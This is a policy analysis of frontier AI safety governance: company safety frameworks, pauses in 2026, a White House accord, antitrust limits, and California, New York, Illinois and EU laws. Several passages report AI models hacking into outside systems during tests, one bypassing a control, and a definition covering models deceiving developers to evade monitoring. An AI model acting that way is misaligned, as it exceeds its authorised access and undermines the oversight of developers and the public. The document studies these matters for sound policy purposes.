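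The new version was only partly a retreat. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and some of these reports need outside review. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also replaced some commitments with public goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached one goal almost three months early by building an automated system that looks for ways around its biological weapons safeguards, but this goal did not require it to hold back a product. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz sees the new version as basically an end to hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he objects that Anthropic will now release a model whenever it persuades itself that the benefits outweigh the risks.

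Google DeepMind changed its Frontier Safety Framework with much less explanation. It gave no clear reason for three changes that Stelling and colleagues found when they compared versions 2.0 and 3.0. The older version named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, while the newer one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". One threshold used to concern AI that could, for example, double the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, but it now mentions only "historical rates", which are harder to measure against. Version 3.0 also allows the company to justify a release by arguing that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Google DeepMind's internal practice may be as strict as before, and its framework covers a wider range of risks than any of the other eleven.

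The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set up a team effort to find new kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent in the April 2025 version, which added a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

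The clearest retreat came from xAI, which is probably not among ARI's three companies. Its draft framework, from February 2025, set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. In August it published the final framework without those thresholds. xAI had also promised outside testing of its safeguards, but the final version states only that it "may" do this.

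### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies commonly include clauses about rivals. Meta's framework applies its threshold only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so the obligation might not apply if another developer has a similar model. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed weaker safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones and Anthropic's model would add little risk.

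There is a reasonable argument for clauses that let a developer's safety standards depend on its rivals. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, a developer that holds back may lose customers without protecting anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But when standards depend on rivals, developers can also lead each other to lower them. Suppose three developers take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 5 percent more risk than the riskiest model on the market. After four releases each, these small increases compound to make the risk they accept about 80 percent higher than at the start.

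OpenAI's clause would prevent this if the company followed it strictly, because its safeguards would have to stay stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's clause has no such requirement. A common legal minimum would limit how far any developer could weaken its safeguards. It would also make the clauses less necessary, since a developer could count on its rivals to meet the minimum.

### When developers held back

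Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts talented people and its rivals copy it to keep up. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always take an interest in those practices. He accepts that a race to the bottom also happens.

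Safety frameworks are his best example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies have since copied its filters for questions about biological weapons. However, publishing a framework is cheap, and the scores suggest that what spread most easily was the document itself. A harder test is whether developers will accept delay, which the race models treat as the main cost of caution. In 2026 there were at least five cases:

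| Month | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until it released a similar model |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, a stage of training | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a successor out in November |
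| November | Anthropic | Work on its next model | At least six weeks |

Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability, and let selected organizations use it to secure their own software. The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

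OpenAI's September pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This is the strongest of the five cases because OpenAI gave up a planned October release over its own test results.

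One reason not to read too much into this is that OpenAI acted late. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Once a company has had public accidents, further accidents threaten its business, so caution may be in its interest even in a race. OpenAI's response to the early warnings is therefore a better test of its caution, and by this account the company failed that test.

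Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei called Anthropic's November delay proactive and said no incident had triggered it. Amodei said the company had pushed back training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in general releases. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

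### What restraint cost

None of the companies has published the cost of these delays. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead, but he gives no figures. Investors did not seem to mind the November delay, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. This is weak evidence that markets don't always punish caution, because rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the same weekend, and some investors may have been buying for that reason.

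The delays were also short. Most lasted days or weeks, and each company could end its own whenever it liked. A two-week pause shows that a developer will accept a small loss, but it is weak evidence that the developer would give up a year's lead. Anthropic's plans suggest that a developer may accept a much shorter delay alone than it would if all developers had to wait. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Without such a law, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

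There is little evidence that rivals followed with delays of their own. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (the company behind the xAI models) and Hassabis of Google DeepMind did publicly agree when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading start-ups could slow down at any time, but that their proposals depended on cooperation and, to some extent, regulation. Competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were all obstacles. OpenAI did postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

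These cases show that competition does not always override safety. They fit a weaker version of the race argument quite well, which is that a developer will slow down on its own when the danger is visible and the delay is short, but wants a rule that applies to all developers before it accepts a long delay.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of about a page. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

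1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

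The accord creates no penalties or new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

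Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already had several of these measures in place. For some of them, however, the accord asks for much more than their published frameworks did. These are the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the five frontier developers on the last three layers:

| | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk oversight |
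|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |

If Google, xAI and Meta set up independent audits and board committees, it would be a large improvement on what they had promised before. The accord would also bring the developers closer to a common standard in form, but it leaves out the most important part, which is how safe a model must be. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if they were intended to do very little. The accord also doesn't slow any developer down, so it leaves the race unchanged in Gan's model.

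The first layer also shows how hard self-policing can be. The wording about hacking followed disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents. Deutscher notes that the leading companies already had controls meant to prevent this, and that an OpenAI model had bypassed one of them. Good intentions did not prevent these incidents, and a legal duty to have controls would not be enough either unless somebody checked that the controls worked.

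### Why rivals cannot simply agree

If each developer would go further as long as the others did too, a contract is the obvious solution, but US antitrust law makes it risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they normally treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal, whatever the reason for them. A joint decision to delay new AI models closely resembles restricting output, so a court might never consider whether the delay improved safety.

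Felstead works through four ways to organize a pause, which come from an earlier proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

- A developer pauses on its own, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- Developers sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a safety test. This carries a considerable risk of being illegal in itself.
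- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if any model fails. This could still count as a coordinated limit on output, but the auditor's independence and objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Antitrust law makes it safer for developers to cooperate on testing than on release timing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Courts weigh the benefits of technical standards instead of condemning them automatically. The meetings planned under the White House accord are probably fairly safe if they deal with test methods and avoid release dates and prices. A shared pace would do the most to slow the race in Gan's model, but unfortunately antitrust law treats that kind of agreement most harshly.

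In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite the executives' public replies to Amodei's September essay as evidence of a conspiracy that shortchanged paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) adds that Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on pace, and that Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

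The consumers have to show there was an agreement, and praising a rival's essay may not amount to one. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat companies as conspirators merely because they watch each other and act alike. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Zuckerberg had already declined to join the push for a slower pace. Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that he cited legal liability and competition.

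There are good reasons for legal scrutiny of agreements between developers. Four dominant companies that agreed to release fewer new models could save money, keep prices high and present the agreement as a safety measure. The consumers' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, argues that it is dangerous to let private agreements between powerful for-profit companies control AI safety. Supporters of a binding public standard could make the same argument.

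Lawyers disagree about whether safety agreements need special protection from antitrust law, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) about this in November. An exemption would allow developers to make an agreement, but each could still gain by breaking it, as in the two-firm example. A legal requirement would remove the antitrust problem and, if enforced well enough, the gain from cheating.

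## What do current laws require, and how did they get there?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that turn some of the frontier developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. The three state laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but let the developer decide how strict the framework is. California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the laws that followed are less strict in almost every respect.

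### What SB 1047 would have done

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version in AGORA, a database of AI laws, covers models that need very large amounts of compute and cost more than $100 million to train (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down quickly, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it.

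Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It had to keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

This ban was a performance rule, though a loose one, because courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The bill listed factors for them to consider, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This would have given developers a legal reason to keep up with their more careful rivals, the opposite of the pressure in the race models.

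The bill would also have required each developer to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the report. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance each year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model.

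The largest fines applied if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they could reach 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and for later violations, 30 percent. If that compute cost $1 billion, the maximum fines were $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

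Modified models were the hardest problem. Anyone with a model's weights, its trained parameters, can fine-tune it by training it a little further on new data, and this can remove its safeguards. Under the bill, a company that spent more than $10 million and a large amount of compute on fine-tuning a covered model became the developer of a new one. For plain copies and many smaller changes, the original developer still had to take reasonable care and account in its tests for what other people might do to the model. However, the drafting was muddled. Read literally, the clause on smaller fine-tuning jobs covered only those that cost more than $10 million, so it left out the cheap changes that worried open-weight developers most.

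### The fight over the bill

In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse that nobody could predict. She also thought the shutdown duty would devastate open-source work, since programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might switch off. She expected universities to suffer too, because their students and researchers depend on open models.

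The shutdown objection was weak by the time she made it. The duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, and Wiener (2024) had already explained in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that he had amended the bill to make this clear. The liability objection was stronger. The bill required reasonable care, not perfect foresight, but a developer that publishes its weights can't stop anyone from removing the safeguards. For a sufficiently dangerous model, reasonable care might mean not publishing the weights.

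Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, more or less accepted this consequence in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He pointed to an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, and noted that nobody could take it back. He wanted a democratic process to weigh the risks and benefits of open release, instead of leaving the choice to the most reckless company. The two researchers disagreed more about whether the bill's effect on the most powerful open models was a flaw than about what that effect would be.

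The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that more than 130 founders and the start-up incubator Y Combinator signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that several start-ups it funded had raised well over $100 million to train models, and that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. It added that large companies already had many lawyers, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel.

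Some of this was wrong or went out of date. A start-up could raise $100 million without spending it on compute for a single model, and the final text did not treat a start-up that made small changes to someone else's model as a developer. Andreessen Horowitz also attacked a requirement to certify risks under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath and does not cover honest mistakes, and the final text required a signed statement without mentioning perjury. But the law could still have affected small companies indirectly, through the models they built on. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source developers find it essentially impossible to track changes to their code, and he expected a significant burden even after the amendments.

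Meta's objection was perhaps the best one. Its executive Rob Sherman complained that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Audits were to begin in January 2026, but the bill gave a state agency until January 2027 to issue rules for auditors and guidance on unreasonable risk, so developers and auditors could have gone a year without either.

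OpenAI (2024) argued mainly about who should regulate, saying in a letter that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with weapons risks and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". By 2026 OpenAI accepted state laws, at least lighter ones. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

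The bill's academic supporters thought it was mild. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum". Developers would have assessed their own risks, would not have needed a license or government permission to release a model, and would not have been strictly liable (liable even without fault). In his article, Bengio also made the race argument in its simplest form, that legal commitments should replace voluntary ones to "level the competitive playing field".

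The professors' letter also described SB 1047 as less restrictive than similar rules in Europe, but CSIS found the reverse for general-purpose models. European lawmakers never considered a mandatory shutdown power or duties for computing providers, and experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. The letter's claim may be fair for AI law as a whole, because the EU's AI Act regulates many other kinds of AI.

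### Was Newsom right about small models?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. However, he accepted that there was a problem to solve, and thought that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

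He was right that size is an imperfect measure of danger. A model trained mainly on biological data might help someone design a pathogen while using far less compute than a general chatbot. SB 1047 would have handled such a case badly, because it covered a newly trained model only if training cost at least $100 million, however dangerous the model was. The state could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the cost minimum was part of the statute, so only the legislature could have changed it.

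But this is a reason to add a rule for dangerous small models, and the veto left large and small models equally unregulated. The bill's gap would justify rejecting it only if the gap made things worse, for instance by making officials complacent about small models. Newsom suggested that this could happen but gave no evidence. He preferred to look at how people use AI, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a dangerous system exists, a government has no good way to enforce limits on what users do with it.

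Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later also makes it hard to believe that small models were the decisive issue. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenue. The legislature acknowledged in the law's text that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law. According to CSIS, lawmakers dropped a draft clause requiring the attorney general to report on such companies and propose a way to manage the risk. Both measures have a gap for small models, and they differ much more in what they require of large ones.

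His request for better evidence was more reasonable. In 2024 there was no agreed way to decide when a model's risk became unreasonable, and SB 1047 would have made large penalties depend on that judgment.

### The turn to disclosure

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned the expert study that became the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025. According to CSIS, the report presents transparency as a way to advance research on frontier AI safety and recommends third-party evaluations and whistleblower protections. This approach answers Meta's objection fairly well. If nobody knows what a good standard would be, a law can first require developers to disclose what they do and what they find. But that leaves no minimum standard in the meantime, and lawmakers may never write one.

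In July 2025 Wiener proposed new transparency and whistleblower provisions for SB 53, a bill he had already introduced (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final version adopts key elements of the expert report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

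*California SB 53* (2025), whose full text is in AGORA, requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. Google DeepMind gave no clear reason for several earlier changes to its framework, and would now have to explain such changes if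 they were material.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California might not require a developer to report a break-in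 like those that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 if the model deceived no one at the company and caused no injuries. SB 1047's definition was broader, since it included the escape of weights and unrequested autonomous behavior whenever either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

SB 53 also protects fewer whistleblowers. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, while SB 1047 covered employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. A programmer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

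The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns more than that in a day.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar path, but in a single bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The March 2026 amendment brought New York closely into line with California, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. CSIS notes that the final text no longer protects whistleblowers or requires third-party evaluation, a requirement that had met fierce opposition.

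The two laws still differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and it also creates an oversight office (Dunne, 2026). But the core duties are the same, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes New York's act as harmonizing with existing rules when many people feared a patchwork. A company that publishes a framework for California should be able to reuse much of that work in New York.

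Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It closely mirrors the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is that each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both earlier states had backed down from requiring an outside check. CSIS records that California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it.

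The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended. These audits could catch clear failures, such as xAI's release of Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share, but would be less useful against a company that promised very little. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups raised concerns about liability, the lack of standards and the effect on open-source work.

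### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives developers of general-purpose models basic duties on technical documentation and copyright. Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS notes that the Act states these duties broadly and leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice.

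A developer that signs the code commits to a safety framework and to outside evaluation of its models. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the European Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

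The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the type of harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger.

The Act's penalties are much larger than California's. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

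| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Required by the code |
| Risk assessment | Publish summaries for each new model | Similar to California | Similar to California | Required by the Act, with details in the code |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 15 days according to CSIS, 72 hours according to Particle News | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
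| Outside checks | Optional, but developers must disclose any use | Optional, but developers must disclose any use | Annual compliance audit | Model evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage critical risks | No specific protection | Protection and confidential channels | Separate EU directive |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
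| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits January 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The Illinois penalties and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the starting dates for California and New York come from KPMG. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois whistleblower provisions.

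### Enforcement so far

In early December 2026, only California's law and the European rules were in force. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and the first Illinois audits were more than a year away.

It is also too early to judge California's law by results. The reports that developers and whistleblowers send to the state are exempt from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish anonymized summaries every year, but the first are not due until January 1, 2027. Until then, outsiders can read the frameworks and model reports but have no official count of the incidents developers have reported. In Europe, the Commission has been able to fine general-purpose model developers for only four months.

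California's modest fines will probably not deter a developer on their own. If the attorney general caught only one violation in four, like the regulator in the two-firm example, a $1 million fine would cost a developer $250,000 on average, which is trivial compared with the value of releasing a frontier model a month early. A company that hid several failures could face several fines, but most of the deterrence would have to come from indirect losses, such as the customers or staff it might lose after a public lawsuit.

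### Does a framework have to be any good?

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects. It does not require the approach to be adequate. The law forbids a developer from breaking its own framework or misleading people about it, but a weak framework is legal if the developer follows it honestly.

The law gives lawyers at every company a reason to replace firm promises with vague ones. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for biological risks, while another promises only to consider such a test. If both release similar models without the test, only the first has broken the law, and it could owe $1 million. Stelling and colleagues already found plenty of vague language in frameworks that companies wrote before any state law applied to them.

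Publication limits this to some extent. Customers, journalists and rivals can compare frameworks, and a developer that deletes a promise has to give a reason in public. The law also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. If a standards body produced a good test for biological risk, a developer that ignored it would leave a visible gap in its framework. Ordinary negligence law still applies too, though only after harm has occurred. Wiener pointed out during the fight over SB 1047 that people harmed by a model can already sue its developer, and a court might then consider whether the company's precautions were reasonable.

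New York has the same gap, and the Illinois audit doesn't close it, because the auditor checks compliance but doesn't set a minimum level of safety. Dunne says the three states' laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. They come close to a common standard for what large developers must write down and report, but they don't set a common level of safety.

The European rules come closer, because the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, not just describe how they would. The code lets each developer propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself, require further safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model if there is a serious concern. The Commission can therefore tell a developer that its precautions are inadequate before anyone has been hurt, whereas California's attorney general can act only if the developer has broken its own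 framework, misled the public or failed to file a required report.

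## Which developers should the rules cover?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers would like to cover any developer whose model could cause a catastrophe, but nobody can reliably measure that in advance, so they need a substitute that companies and regulators can both check. Possible substitutes are training compute, training cost, revenue, research spending, measured capability, and a regulator's decision to designate a particular model. Each misses some dangerous models or covers some harmless ones, and most laws and proposals combine two or more.

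### How much training is 10²⁶ FLOP?

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × parameters × tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the chips perform roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. A model with one trillion active parameters therefore reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens:

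6 × 10¹² parameters × 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Caputo (2025) estimates in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that leading models at the time were trained on around 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on that many tokens crosses the European threshold at about 110 billion active parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion. A model with 500 billion active parameters would take 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is more than four times the European threshold and less than half the American one.

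Compute has advantages as a test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that it is a single number that others can verify and that a developer can estimate before training begins. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research shows that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP in particular. Most supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that used the same number, meant it as a rough marker for the generation of models after GPT-4.

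### What the count leaves out

Developers and regulators first have to agree on which operations to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including abandoned versions. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has recommended leaving out abandoned versions and repeated work. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its final training run, 2 × 10²⁵ on abandoned versions and 1 × 10²⁵ on generating training text with another model. The full count is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the American threshold, but the final run alone is under it.

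SB 53, as recorded in AGORA, counts toward its threshold any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer does after the original training run, but it does not mention abandoned versions or machine-written training text. Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that only reduces risk, such as filtering abusive images out of the training data. If that work counted, a developer just below the threshold could stay there by doing less of it.

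A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model even if compute is counted perfectly, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years. A model with that ability would be just as dangerous, but the state laws would no longer cover a company that trained it.

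A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which excluded the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model used to help train it. JD Supra notes that California's law has no explicit rule for distilled models.

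Computing power used to run a model does not count toward the threshold either. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers and does better the longer it works. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations to produce one token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and a million tokens of reasoning takes a thousand times as many. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a smaller model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model.

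The last gap concerns changes to an existing model. If one company publishes an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an unrelated company trains it with another 3 × 10²⁵, the finished model has taken 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, so on a literal reading it covers neither company. SB 1047 had a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million, but it applied only if the original model was already above the main threshold.

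Casper and colleagues accept part of this gap. They would not count the compute used to build other developers' free models, because the information is often unavailable and anyone can use those models. They would treat formal partners as one developer, and might count the compute used for anything the same developer had published in about the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

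Despite these gaps, compute is still a fairly good way to find the leading developers, though it is poor evidence that everyone else's models are safe. Caputo worried in early 2025 that if larger training runs stopped driving progress, many more companies would build frontier models and regulators would lose track of them. That had not happened by May 2026, when Sexton's list of frontier models included only seven companies.

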